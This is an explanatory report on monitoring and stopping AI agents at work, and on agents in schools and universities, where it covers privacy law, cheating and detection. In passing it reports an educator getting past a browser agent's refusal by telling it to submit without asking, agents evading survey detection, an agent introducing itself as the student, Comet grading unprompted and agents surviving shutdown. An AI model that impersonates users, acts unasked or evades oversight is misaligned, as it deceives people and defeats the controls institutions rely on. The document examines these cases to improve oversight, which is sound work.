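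On 27 November, Cowork still stored conversation history on the employee's computer when it ran there, and Anthropic said administrators could not centrally manage or delete it. Enterprise administrators could retrieve the content through the Compliance API but could not yet delete these sessions through it. If the broker in Dublin had to erase Mary Byrne's medical history from everywhere the agent had put it, somebody would probably have to go to the employee's laptop.

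Customers on Team plans, often smaller organisations, have no access to the Compliance API and must rely on OpenTelemetry. Even on Enterprise plans, the API doesn't return Claude Code sessions that run in the cloud. If a developer moves a task from her laptop to the cloud, her employer can no longer see it through the API.

### Half an hour of wrong dates

OpenAI's *New tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* announced the company's current logging system on 11 December 2025 and promised "minutes-level latency" between an event and its appearance in the log. The system writes events to files that each cover roughly ten minutes and that nobody can alter afterwards. For workspace agents, the logs cover messages, runs, calls to connectors, and changes to the schedules or events that start the agent. Administrators can also retrieve each agent's full configuration.

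As of 29 April 2026, OpenAI said that 99% of events reached the log in under 30 minutes. An agent that changes a record every ten seconds can make up to 180 changes in that time before the administrator's software can read the log entry for the first. If late events are spread evenly, about two of those 180 changes will take longer than 30 minutes to appear.

Thirty minutes is close to the worst case, and most events probably arrive sooner. Many office agents are also much slower than this one. The accounts department's agent, which attempts 100 write actions a day, would make about six in half an hour if it worked steadily over an eight-hour day. A supporter of monitoring could reasonably say that six wrong dates are a nuisance and that the log makes them easy to find.

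But the delay in the log is only part of the time the agent has. Somebody must also read the alert and decide what to do, and the stop must take effect. If an agent makes one change every *s* seconds, the number it makes before it stops is roughly

(log delay + decision time + stopping time) ÷ *s*

with all the times in seconds. Suppose the person on duty takes ten minutes to decide and the stop takes five minutes to work. The live stream is assumed to produce an alert within a minute.

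| How the organisation finds out | Delay before anyone can know | Total time | Changes made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone reads the log the next morning | 15 hours | 15 hours 15 minutes | 5,490 |
| Software checks a log with a 30-minute delay and raises an alert | 30 minutes | 45 minutes | 270 |
| A live stream raises an alert | 1 minute | 16 minutes | 96 |
| The same, but the agent may make only one change a minute | 1 minute | 16 minutes | 16 |

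Having software check the log at all helps most. Replacing the log with a live stream then cuts the damage by about two thirds. After that, nearly all the remaining delay is the time it takes a person to respond and the agent to stop, so a faster log would hardly help.

### Stopping an agent that is already running

The five minutes in that example come from OpenAI, which says that removing a permission from a role in ChatGPT can take up to five minutes to take effect. In that time, the invoice agent can change another 30 records. OpenAI's guide to roles doesn't say whether a run already in progress stops when its user loses access. An administrator should test this with a harmless agent before she needs to rely on removing access to stop a run.

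OpenAI says administrators can also suspend, unpublish or delete workspace agents. It warns that deletion is permanent, so it is usually better to suspend an agent first. The agent may have only a small fault that its builder can fix by republishing an earlier version.

Cowork is harder to restrain in the middle of a task, because new network limits don't apply to sessions that are already running. Anthropic warns that these sessions also keep their old monitoring configuration, because Cowork loads its OpenTelemetry settings when a session starts. An administrator who becomes suspicious of a running session can't use these settings to watch it more closely or cut it off from the internet, and may have to ask the employee to stop it.

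If she can't reach him, she can block the agent's access to the accounting system. This is easier if the agent has its own account. If it uses the clerk's account, she has to lock the clerk out too, but an afternoon's lockout is worth it to prevent several thousand wrong dates.

Stopping an agent is harder when it has handed parts of its task to other agents. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe how agents can keep running after someone shuts down the supervising agent that started them. They recommend that a shutdown pass automatically to every agent further down. As a precaution, they also recommend that each of those agents have a time limit and that the platform cap how many can run at once.

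Even if an administrator stops an agent promptly, some records may already be wrong. If the invoice agent halts halfway through the list, half the suppliers have wrong due dates, and nothing in the accounting system marks which ones. The administrator then needs the log to identify which records to restore.

### What a log cannot show

The log might show that the agent opened the invoice, read "03/04" and changed the first record, but not necessarily why it went on to change the rest. Anthropic's transcripts never include thinking blocks, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. They also omit the standing instructions that the software gives Claude at the start of a session, and the mistake might have begun with those instructions.

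In *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten people who work on AI governance. They report that such experts often value "decision traces", which include the model's reasoning and each tool it used, above ordinary logs. The experts called these traces a "gold-mine" for finding faults.

Reid and colleagues agree that the reasoning is one of the best tools available, but caution that it may not match the strategy the model follows. An investigator could use the invoice agent's reasoning as a lead. If the agent wrote that it suspected a mix-up over date formats, she could give it a test invoice with an unambiguous date and see whether the behaviour stops, which would be better evidence than the reasoning alone.

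A log may also not show whether a person or an agent did something. When Claude works in a browser on an employee's computer, its traffic comes from that computer, so the website's operator sees what looks like the employee's own visit. If the clerk and her agent both use her account in the accounting system, the system's history will show her name beside both sets of changes. The company can often tell them apart by matching the times with Cowork's records, which show whether the user approved an action or the software allowed it automatically, but only if it was already collecting those records.

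Scheduled and automated runs can be hard to trace. When Cowork runs a scheduled task in the cloud, Anthropic records each run as a separate session without the task's name or schedule. In ChatGPT, a company's own software can start a workspace agent through an API, but as of June 2026 OpenAI returned no reference number for the run. An investigator may have to match requests to runs by their times.

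The Compliance API also doesn't capture a response if the user cancels the request before Claude finishes. A clerk who presses stop when she sees something alarming is right to do so, but the transcript may lack the words that alarmed her, so she should write down what she saw.

### Watching many agents at once

One administrator can follow one invoice agent fairly closely, but Elsayed and Jones describe companies whose employees have created thousands of agents with tools that require little programming. Nearly all the practitioners they interviewed wanted a registry before anything else. The practitioners also feared agents "tasking themselves indefinitely" with no clear owner to stop them, and one asked where the "kill switch in the chain" was.

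In a separate survey of 370 executives involved in AI governance, 80.2% rated software that blocks agents from breaking policy as critical or highly critical, and 76.1% said the same of audit trails. Both researchers work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, so they have a commercial interest in these answers. The survey helps show what worries these executives, but it doesn't measure how often agents run out of control.

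Reid and colleagues explain why adding more reviewers may not be enough. Agents produce more activity than people can examine, and the volume grows with the number of agents. Reviewers tire, as staff do with approval prompts, and may also come to trust the output and gradually lose the skill to judge it. Months can pass before a serious mistake gets through, so nobody notices that the reviews have stopped working.

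One recommendation is to limit how much each reviewer handles. When the queue exceeds that limit, the organisation should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or bring in more people. Managers may dislike making agents wait for reviewers, since they bought the agents to save time. But rushed reviews also cost money, and they provide little protection.

Reviewers may also struggle to understand what agents do when they work together, even if the log records every step. For example, a furniture shop might have one agent that sets prices and another that orders stock. When the warehouse has too many sofas, the pricing agent cuts the price. Sales rise, so the ordering agent buys more sofas, and the pricing agent cuts the price again. Each decision looks sensible in its own agent's records, but the shop is losing money on every sofa. Reid and colleagues call this "diffuse causation"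 because the harm comes from the combination of steps rather than any single one.

They suggest making such cases easier to follow by having each agent attach a short, readable note when it passes work to another, stating the goal, the task and the relevant background. The organisation can then test its reviewers by asking them to reconstruct a finished piece of work from the records and checking how much they get right. If the shop's manager can't use the records to explain why the warehouse is full, more records of the same kind won't help her.

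As of mid-2026, the companies that Reid and colleagues consulted seldom connected agents to each other deliberately. The exception was programming, where a coding agent may start several others to share the work. Even without a deliberate connection, two employees' agents can affect each other through a shared calendar or spreadsheet.

### What monitoring reveals about employees

If an employer uses the Compliance API, the record includes an employee's conversations with Cowork, whether she is asking it to reconcile invoices or to help her word a request for medical leave. Anthropic does not mask personal data or passwords in these transcripts and advises customers to treat them as sensitive. It keeps transcripts of sessions on employees' computers for six years unless the organisation has set a different period or has enabled HIPAA. At a university, similar records could contain a student's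 unfinished essay or her questions about a disability.

An organisation has reason to collect this material because agents reach systems it has to protect. Niemi describes how the software company Elastic monitors its own staff's use of Claude Code and Cowork, and points out that both can connect to internal systems and so need the security team's attention. Elastic sells monitoring software, but the point also holds for companies that don't. The broker in Dublin could hardly investigate the email to the wrong Mary Byrne without seeing what the employee had typed.

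But the record also creates risks. It would contain a second copy of Mary Byrne's medical history, which anyone with access to the transcripts could read. Managers may be tempted to use the record to judge how hard people work. Employees who expect that may move their awkward questions, and some of their work, to personal accounts that the employer can't see.

An organisation can notice a problem without collecting everything. Current versions of Cowork leave the text of prompts and responses out of the OpenTelemetry stream unless an administrator turns it on. The stream still includes employees' email addresses and the names of the folders they connect, and a folder name such as "Grievance against manager" reveals a good deal by itself. Some older versions of the desktop app do send the text if nobody has configured the setting, so an administrator who wants only the basic events should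 explicitly turn the text off on every computer.

An organisation can reasonably send basic events to the monitoring tools and open transcripts only after an incident, with the agreement of two people from different departments. Employees should know about this beforehand. The organisation should also choose how long to keep transcripts before it enables the Compliance API. If it later shortens the period, the API immediately stops returning transcripts older than the new limit, but Anthropic still stores each message for the period that applied when it captured the message.

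By contrast, OpenAI's compliance logs lasted 30 days by default as of June 2026, and OpenAI told customers who needed them for longer to download them continuously. The shorter period is better for employees' privacy, but a university that uses an agent to mark exams would have to download the logs to meet the AI Act's six-month minimum. A company that discovers a mistake after six weeks would find the logs gone unless it had downloaded them.

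### Alerts, limits and actions the organisation can undo

An automatic alert works best when it is triggered by something the agent should rarely do. For the invoice agent, an administrator might set alerts for any change to a supplier's bank details, or for more than 20 changed records in ten minutes. The second alert would catch the wrong due dates after about three and a half minutes, plus the delay in the log.

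Alerts also produce false alarms. The agent in the earlier example attempts 100 write actions a day, of which one in 500 would do harm. If an alert catches 90% of the harmful actions but also goes off for 2% of the harmless ones, it produces on average 0.18 genuine alerts a day and two false ones, so about one alert in twelve is real. An employee can manage that for one agent, but with fifty such agents she would get about 109 alerts a day and would probably start dismissing them, as people dismiss approval prompts.

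The organisation could let the software pause the agent without waiting the ten minutes the administrator takes to decide. Pausing an invoice agent unnecessarily twice a day does little harm, since the invoices can wait until somebody has checked. Automatic pausing would be a poor choice for an agent that answers urgent messages from customers.

Administrators can set a rate limit without having to judge which actions are harmful. In the live-stream example, limiting the agent to one change a minute cut the damage from 96 records to 16. A spending limit can be a rough substitute. In the workplace software Notion, agents pause when they reach certain credit limits, according to Notion's *Update agent status*, although the workspace's limit doesn't apply to agents whose use is billed another way. But an agent may be able to ruin many records cheaply, so a spending limit could take effect long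 after the harm is done.

How quickly an administrator must act depends on when a mistake becomes permanent. If a company pays its suppliers every Friday and an agent enters wrong due dates on Tuesday, little harm is done as long as someone restores the correct ones by Thursday, so even a slow log would reveal the mistake in time. An email to the wrong client does its harm immediately, and the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, too fast for any stop button to prevent it. Reid and colleagues add that once an action takes effect in another organisation, the first organisation can't reverse it without the other's cooperation.

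An administrator should require approvals or delays for actions that send something outside the company or destroy something, and rely on monitoring for actions the company can undo. She can test the monitoring by having a colleague start a harmless agent without telling her when. The agent adds a line to a test spreadsheet every ten seconds until she notices and stops it. The number of lines shows how many records a faulty agent working at that rate would have changed.

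## Agents in schools and universities

Schools and universities buy many of the same products as companies, but agents cause them a problem that companies mostly don't have. A university assigns an essay only to see what a student has learned, so an essay written by an agent is of no use to it, whereas an employer can still use an accounts clerk's work if an agent finishes it. Schools and universities must configure the agents they provide, often for younger users and under stricter rules about records. They must also deal with students' own agents, which can do coursework even if no administrator has enabled them.

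### The agents a university provides

In December 2025, OpenAI's *RBAC Settings Recommendations for Edu* suggested roles for universities that use ChatGPT Edu. The university imports its groups of students, staff and faculty from its directory and gives each group a role. Someone who belongs to no group can search the web and share custom versions of ChatGPT inside the university, but can do little else. Students also get deep research, a recording tool, and Codex with internet access. Staff and faculty get all of this and may publish their custom versions to the whole workspace. Only people who have completed the university's training may publish them outside the university.

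Codex may thus do the same things for a student as for a professor, although the two differ in what they may share. This makes sense for computing students, who can't do much with a coding agent that can't download anything. But Codex can also complete their programming assignments, and these roles don't distinguish courses that allow this from courses that forbid it. Because OpenAI's ordinary roles can only add permissions, a university that wanted to make the distinction would have to remove Codex from the general student role and restore it for particular courses. Students on a course without Codex could still use it through a personal account.

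The same document recommended switching on connectors, which administrators could then enable only for the whole workspace. Most connectors could only read data, and OpenAI saw no "significant risk" in that. This was too reassuring, given the risk of prompt injection. OpenAI did advise universities to restrict access in the connected system too. For example, a university can use its Microsoft settings to stop students from connecting their university mailboxes while allowing staff to connect theirs. OpenAI has since added more write actions and controls for individual roles, so a university that followed the 2025 advice should review what it enabled.

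A lecturer with ChatGPT Edu could also build a workspace agent that uses the reading list to answer students' questions. If she connects it to the student records system through her own account and shares that connection, her students may be able to use the agent to see each other's marks.

Some learning platforms, the websites where teachers post material and students submit work, now include their own agents. Half of all students in North America use Instructure's Canvas, according to the James G. Martin Center's *Agentic AI Comes for Teaching* (2026). The Canvas agent can act through more than 500 of the platform's software interfaces, and an administrator has to activate it, according to Instructure's *IgniteAI Agent for Canvas*. In March 2026 Instructure extended the agent to teachers, who can ask it to build course modules, write marking criteria or move every due date in a course.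 The setting for teachers appears only if the administrators' version is on, according to Instructure's *IgniteAI Agent release notes* (2026). Instructure (2026) also promised that institutions could enable its AI features for a single department or course.

The James G. Martin Center, an American think tank that writes about universities, objects to agents marking students' work because marking is how teachers find out what their students have learned. If an agent sets the criteria and awards the marks, a teacher may know only that everyone has submitted something. The objection hardly applies when an agent moves due dates, because a teacher can check those changes in a minute. An administrator could therefore enable agents for clerical work first and leave marking to teachers, particularly in the EU, where marking by AI will count as a high-risk use.

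### Which agents are open to pupils under 18

Providers set age limits for each feature separately, so a pupil who is allowed to use a company's chatbot may be barred from using its agents. Google treats everyone at a primary or secondary school as under 18 unless an administrator marks them as adults. It opened the Gemini chatbot to pupils of all ages in June 2025 but launched the Gemini assistant in Chrome that autumn for adults only.

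The age setting applies to many Google services at once. If an administrator marks the oldest pupils as adults so that they can use one blocked service, the assistant in Chrome may also become available to them.

In summer 2025 Microsoft opened Copilot to pupils aged 13 and over whose schools enable it. It relies on the age group recorded in a pupil's account to determine whether they are old enough.

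| Feature | Open to pupils under 18? | As of |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini chatbot, school accounts | Yes, if the school allows it | June 2025 |
| Gemini in Chrome | No | Launch, autumn 2025 |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, school accounts | From 13, if the school allows it | Summer 2025 |
| Workspace agents, ChatGPT's plan for teachers | No, the plan is for school staff | April 2026 |
| Canvas's IgniteAI Agent | No, it is for administrators and teachers | March 2026 |

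Copilot can contain agents, so an administrator can't tell from its age limit which actions a 13-year-old can start. To find out, the administrator can create a test account with a pupil's age and try to send an email or edit a shared file through Copilot.

Local rules can be stricter than the provider's. *These teachers fight AI cheating with classes* (Tiku, September 2026) reported that New York's mayor had temporarily banned generative AI for pupils below high school.

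### An agent that can read student records

Suppose a US college gives its advisers an agent that reads students' grades and attendance, identifies those who are falling behind, and drafts a message to each of them. If the college receives money from the US Department of Education, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) generally requires it to get written consent before disclosing personal information from a student's education records.

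FERPA lets a college share student records with an AI provider without each student's signed consent if the provider qualifies as a "school official." To qualify, the provider must do work the college would otherwise give to its own employees, and it may use the records only for the purpose for which it received them. The college must also directly control how the provider uses and keeps the records. A contract for a university plan can satisfy these conditions. An adviser who uploads students' grades to her personal account is in a much weaker position, because the college has no control over that account.

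The college must also use "reasonable methods" to ensure that its staff see only records in which they have a legitimate educational interest. If each adviser signs in to the records system with her own account, the system can limit the agent to her 40 students. If the agent uses a shared account, she can also ask it about the other 1,960. The college could then fall short of its legal duty even if every setting in the AI product works as intended.

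Suppose one of the struggling college students is 17, and the agent copies his parents into its message. FERPA rights pass from parents to the student when he turns 18 or enrols at a college, whichever comes first, so the college generally needs his consent to tell his parents about his grades. There are exceptions, such as when his parents claim him as a dependant for tax. If he were at a high school, his parents would still hold the rights, and the school could send them the same message without his consent. A permission to email the contacts in a student's record covers parents in both cases unless somebody has built the rule into it.

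The US Supreme Court decided in *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002) that students can't sue under FERPA. The Department of Education can withhold funding from an institution that breaks the law. If a contractor improperly passes records on, the Department can also require the institution to deny that contractor access to records for at least five years.

A second law, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), may apply when pupils are under 13. It requires companies to get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting personal information from them online. COPPA mostly doesn't apply if only teachers use the agent and it reads records the school already holds, but it does apply if a middle school lets its 12-year-olds type to the agent themselves.

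The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces COPPA, has issued guidance that lets a school consent in the parents' place if the company uses the data only for the school's educational purposes. When the FTC amended its COPPA rule in 2025, it considered adding this arrangement but did not, so schools still depend on the guidance. Companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the amendments. They cannot keep children's data indefinitely and must have a written retention policy. They also need separate parental consent to disclose the data to others unless the disclosure is integral to the service, and the FTC does not consider training AI integral. Before enabling an agent for young pupils, an administrator should ask how long the provider keeps their conversations, who else receives them, and whether anyone trains a model on them.

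In England, the Department for Education published product safety standards for generative AI in January 2026, revising the expectations it had issued a year earlier. They mainly set out what suppliers' products for schools should do, such as filter harmful content, alert staff to worrying use and resist attempts to bypass safeguards. The revision added protection against manipulation and emotional dependence. It also covered cognitive development, out of concern that products will do pupils' thinking for them. An agent that completes homework on request would be hard to reconcile with this part of the standards.

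These standards are not law, but the safeguarding guidance that schools in England must follow expects schools to have suitable filtering and monitoring. A filter that checks what a pupil types and reads may miss a message the agent sends from another application, so the school should ask the supplier whether the safeguards cover the agent's actions as well as its conversation. UK data protection law will usually also require a school to assess the risks to pupils before it uses an agent on their records.

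A school also has a duty to take reasonable care of its pupils, though the details differ between England and the American states. Suppose a school lets an agent sort the messages in its pastoral mailbox, and the agent labels a pupil's account of abuse at home as "routine", so nobody opens it for a week. A court would ask whether the school had taken reasonable precautions, and blaming the software would be a weak defence. The school could let the agent sort questions about timetables and lunch money, and have a trained person read everything sent to the pastoral address.

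### A student's own agent in an online course

An agentic browser is a web browser with a built-in agent that can click, type and submit in the user's logged-in session. Two of them, Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, worried teachers in autumn 2025. Anna Mills, who teaches writing at the College of Marin in California, tried Comet in a free Canvas account with no real students' data. It "jumped right into completing quizzes", she writes in *The time to reckon with AI agents in digital learning spaces*. The University of Missouri System's *AI Agents* lists similar demonstrations by other educators, in which agents found and completed assignments that were due.

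Yun Moh, who designs college courses, gave ChatGPT's agent an exercise meant to help classmates get to know each other. The agent introduced itself to the classmates as Moh, according to The Verge's *Tech companies don’t care that students use their AI agents to cheat*.

Educators set up these demonstrations to show what was possible, so they don't measure how many students use agents this way. By August 2026, instructors across the United States were describing submissions they believed had come from AI, according to *AI agents are taking entire online courses for cheating students*, a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express. More than half of American college students had taken at least one online class in the previous year. Most of the instructors' clues, such as a polished essay from a student who had just failed a punctuation test, would look the same whether an agent submitted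 the work or the student pasted it from a chatbot.

Agents also differ in which tasks they will carry out. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) tested three browser agents on online surveys in February 2026. With two ordinary prompts, tried ten times each, Perplexity's agent completed 19 of 20 surveys, Claude's 14 and Gemini's none. When the prompts told the agents to evade detection, Claude finished only three attempts and Perplexity two, because the agents were more likely to recognise that the researcher wanted authentic human answers. Surveys aren't coursework, and newer versions may behave differently, but the experiment shows that a provider's choices can matter a good deal. According to The Verge, some educators found that agents occasionally refused academic assignments too, but inconsistently. Mills got past this safeguard in Atlas by telling it to submit assignments without asking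 for permission.

Teachers also use these browsers. The University of Missouri System mentions a case in which Comet reportedly logged into Canvas and began grading work and writing feedback without anyone asking it to. The FERPA problem is clearer here than with a student's agent, because a teacher who opens her gradebook in such a browser may be giving education records to a company that has no contract with the university.

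### Why the platform's log shows a student

When a student logs in to Canvas, the platform gives her browser a code that identifies her session. The browser sends the code back with everything she does, such as opening a quiz or choosing an answer. If an agent in the same browser chooses the answer, the browser sends the same kind of request with the same code. The log shows her account, the time and the answer, but not whether she or the agent chose it.

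Asking for a second proof of identity at login does little to stop agents, because the student can provide it and then hand the session to the agent. California Virtual Campus' *Safeguarding Academic Integrity in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025) adds that agentic browsers identify themselves to websites as ordinary browsers such as Chrome. An agent that runs on its provider's servers may be easier to spot, because its requests come from the provider's network instead of the student's home.

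Behaviour such as finishing four quizzes in six minutes can suggest that a student used an agent, because few people work that fast. But when Moh's colleagues looked for submissions that came too quickly, they found agents "extremely elusive to identify" because the agents could change their pace. A student who has read the material in advance may also answer quickly.

### Who should stop the agents

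California Virtual Campus, which supports online courses at the state's community colleges, asked Instructure in November 2025 to build tools that detect and block agents. It also wanted Instructure to make agreements with AI companies to keep agents out of parts of Canvas. In October 2025, the Modern Language Association (MLA), an American organisation for teachers and scholars of language and literature, asked that institutions have "the ability and option to block agentic AI when needed", in a statement quoted by Downes.

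Mills, who helped draft the statement, concedes that students will find other ways to cheat. She argues in MLA's *Educational Technologies and AI Agents* (2025) that companies shouldn't make fraud "easy and cheap" and leave teachers to deal with it. Her colleague Matthew Kirschenbaum worries more that universities are handing their core work to suppliers. He urges faculty to join the committees that choose software and sign contracts, since "that's where the decisions get made".

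Instructure told The Verge that it "will never be able to completely disallow AI agents" and can't control software on a student's own device. A request on the company's user forum, *[Account Settings] Block AI Agents from Logging in to Canvas*, drew a reply from Renee Carney of its community team, who pointed out that institutions can already stop students from creating API tokens. These tokens let a program use Canvas without a browser, so the restriction blocks many scripts but doesn't affect the Comet browser.

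Instructure's other answer is that it doesn't want to block AI altogether, because it hopes to find better ways of teaching with it. That may be a sensible policy, but it doesn't address the MLA's request, which was for the option to block agents, not a ban everywhere. A university might want to allow agents in a digital marketing course but not in first-year French. Stopping some agents could still be useful even though it is impossible to stop them all.

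Blackboard, another learning platform, opposes agents that replace learning but says that no platform can reliably detect them on its own. Blackboard's *Responding to the Threat of AI Agents in Pedagogy* (2026) asks the companies that make agents to adopt HTTP Message Signatures. The agent's maker uses a secret key to sign each request the agent sends, and the platform checks the signature against a public key to confirm that the request came from that company's agent. Blackboard promises to give administrators tools to track the use of agents if they carry such signatures. A university could then allow an agent to summarise a reading but not to submit a quiz.

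A valid signature shows that an agent sent the request, but a request without one could come from a person or from an agent that doesn't sign. The scheme therefore depends on companies making their agents sign, and so far they have resisted. Perplexity told the New York Times that making agents identify themselves "would put the student's privacy and security at risk". This concern has some merit, because a student with a disability may use an agent to get around a badly designed page and not want every teacher to know. But she could get permission for that, as she would for extra time in an exam, and privacy seems a weak reason to hide from a university that software took its quiz.

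A reader who commented on Mills' essay argued that if the large companies made their agents refuse coursework, smaller ones would sell agents that didn't. Mills hoped that running an agent on one's own computer would remain rare because it takes some expertise, but the popularity of OpenClaw since then makes that less likely. Refusals by the large companies' agents might still reduce cheating by less determined students. Carol Sewell, who teaches in the California State University system, told the New York Times that much of the cheating probably reflects students' frenzied lives more than "fundamental dishonesty". A student who would let the browser she already has finish a quiz may not go looking for a special agent to do it.

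In September 2025 Google paused a "homework help" button in Chrome after teachers complained and the Washington Post reported on it. Google described the button as a test of a shortcut to an existing image-search tool, which remained available. Public pressure therefore made cheating slightly less convenient, which is roughly what Mills is asking for.

### What the platforms offer and how well detection works

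McMaster University and Carleton University both use Brightspace, a learning platform made by the company D2L, and have warned their teachers about AI agents. McMaster's *AI Browsers and Agentic AI* describes agents' activity as "currently undetectable" on Brightspace and other learning platforms, and Carleton's *November Spotlight on AI in Teaching and Learning* adds that nobody can technically block it. Both assessments come from the universities rather than from D2L.

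Goodman (2026) disagrees in *Field Notes*, an article for the platform Moodle. She describes Agent Detection Lite, an add-on from the company Cursive. It examines how someone writes and moves around the site, their browser's characteristics, signs that software has inserted text into the page, and the requests that reach the server. An agent's finished answer may look like a student's, but the add-on looks for differences in how it was entered.

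Blackboard has since added Cursive to its products, but it emphasises a different use. Blackboard's *Teach, Reach, and Demonstrate* (2026) promotes Cursive as a way to verify authorship and says that detection has shown "inaccuracies and bias". The software records drafting and revision as a student writes, and a teacher reviews the record. It also works with Canvas, Moodle and Brightspace, according to Blackboard's *Cursive*.

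| Platform | What an institution can use | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Canvas | Limits on students' API tokens, data on students' activity, lockdown browsers and proctoring from partners | Token limits don't affect agents in a student's browser |
| Blackboard | Cursive's record of the writing process, available in the United States in 2026 | It covers writing, so it is little help with a multiple-choice quiz |
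| Brightspace | A lockdown browser for quizzes | It doesn't cover discussions and ordinary assignments |
| Moodle | Agent Detection Lite | Moodle and Cursive give no error rates |

Neither Goodman nor Cursive's *Agent Detection via a Multi-Layered Signal Interpretation System* reports how often the software misses an agent or mistakes a person for one. *A Penny for Your Prompts* offers some independent support for the idea, since it found that agents had distinctive input patterns. But it tested three agents on surveys, and some could get around the surveys' restrictions.

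In *Detecting AI-Assisted Cheating in Online Exams through Behavior Analytics*, Akçapınar (2025) counted how often 52 students selected text, right-clicked or left the exam page during a supervised computer exam, then used software to group students with similar totals. Such a group may include students who cheated, but also students who select text to keep their place while reading. He calls the study preliminary, and it doesn't establish an error rate for agents.

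Even a small error rate can affect many students, because a platform would check each of them repeatedly. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of honest quiz attempts, and 300 honest students each take ten quizzes. If the errors are independent, each student has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, chance of at least one false accusation, so about 29 of the 300 would be accused. In practice, the errors might fall repeatedly on the same people, such as those who dictate their answers or use a screen reader. Fewer students would then be accused, but each would be accused several times, and a teacher might mistake the repetition for proof.

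Before relying on a detector, a university could measure how often it wrongly flags honest attempts. It could pay volunteers to take practice quizzes, some by hand and some with different agents, and include students who use assistive software. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of honest attempts has only about a 5% chance of flagging none of 300 (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049), so if it flags none of 300, its true rate is probably below 1%. The university would have to repeat the test as agents change. Until it has tested the detector, a flag is a reason to talk to the student about her work, but poor grounds for punishing her.

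### A school's laptop and a student's own

An institution has much more control if it owns the computer. Blackboard's *The Latest Front in the Battle for Academic Integrity* argues that real prevention is possible only where the institution controls the network or the device, which schools might be able to do but universities mostly can't. On a school-managed laptop, the administrator can stop pupils from installing other browsers and extensions, and the Chrome policies for auto browse apply.

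| Control | School-managed laptop | Student's own computer |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking agentic browsers and extensions | Yes | No |
| Chrome's policies for its assistant and agent | Yes | Only while she uses Chrome through her school account |
| Blocking agents' web addresses | Yes, and at home too if the filter runs on the laptop | Only on the institution's Wi-Fi |
| Lockdown browser | Yes | Yes, if she installs it, but only during the exam |
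| Preventing use of a second device | No | No |

The problem in the last row makes the controls in all the other rows less effective. A pupil whose school laptop blocks Comet can use it to open Canvas on the family computer with the same password. If every pupil has a school laptop, the school could prevent this by accepting quiz logins only from those laptops. The pupil would then have to read the question herself, though she could still photograph it with her phone and copy out the answer.

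A university can't easily impose such a rule on students who bring their own computers. It can use a lockdown browser, which students install themselves and which restricts the device during the test, according to Vanderbilt University's *December 2025 Updates to Brightspace* (2025). Students may accept that for a final exam, but they are less likely to accept it for every discussion post in a fifteen-week course. These posts are among the easiest tasks for an agent.

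### Changing the assessment

Many teachers have concluded that they should change what they ask students to do. In August 2026, an MIT committee found that AI can complete almost all written assignments for the university's undergraduates (Spitalniak, 2026, *AI can complete ‘almost’ all written assignments for MIT undergrads, report says*). The committee wants faculty to be able to revise their courses quickly, without "multi-committee, year-long review processes".

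Some of the new assignments give students less reason to cheat. Students in an online statistics class at the City University of New York earned part of their participation grade by naming the clearest and "muddiest" concept in each unit and saying why, and they had little to gain by faking confusion. Other assignments ask for more evidence of the student's reasoning. Andrew Zeiser, who teaches supply chain management at John Carroll University in Cleveland, has students play a simulation game and then explain their decisions, according to Tiku.

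Mills doubts that redesigning assignments can solve the problem, because a student who tells an agent to do all her homework may never read it, and even an interesting assignment can't motivate somebody who hasn't read it. She expects that an agent could complete much of her own online writing course, even though it includes personal reflection, a choice of topics and comments on other students' work. Her objection is convincing against assignments that rely on the student's interest, but much weaker against an assessment in which a teacher watches the student work or questions her about it afterwards.

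The University of Missouri System's *AI testing threats and countermeasures* rates how vulnerable several exam arrangements are to this kind of cheating, based on judgement rather than measurement. "Vulnerable" means that the university thinks staff would often fail to detect it.

| Exam arrangement | Agents | Covert use of AI, or smart glasses |
|---|---|---|
| On paper, in the room | Defeats | Makes difficult |
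| In Canvas, in the room | Makes difficult | Makes difficult |
| In a lockdown browser, in the room | Defeats | Makes difficult |
| In Canvas, online | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| In a lockdown browser, online | Defeats | Vulnerable |
| Online with Honorlock, a remote proctoring service, and its browser control | Defeats | Makes difficult |

On these ratings, agents are easier to keep out of an exam than hidden phones. A lockdown browser stops the agent when a student takes the exam at home, but the student can still cheat using older methods. Only supervision, in person or remote, makes both kinds of cheating harder.

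In-person exams also exclude people. According to Mills, fully online classes made up 57% of the courses at California's community colleges in 2023, and many of their students have jobs, children or disabilities that keep them away from campus. But she told 404 Media, in *What's the point of school when AI can do your homework*, that those students have the most to lose if employers stop trusting online degrees. Marina Aminy, who directs California Virtual Campus, suggests a compromise in which an online course has one classroom exam, offered on several days.

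The university could also use one supervised exam to check the marks from the rest of the course. If a class averages 92% on its online quizzes and 55% on similar questions in the exam room, something is wrong, although nerves, unfamiliar conditions or open notes at home could explain part of the gap. The university could make the same comparison for courses taught before agentic browsers existed, to see whether the gap has grown. It would learn how far to trust its online marks without having to decide which students had used an agent.
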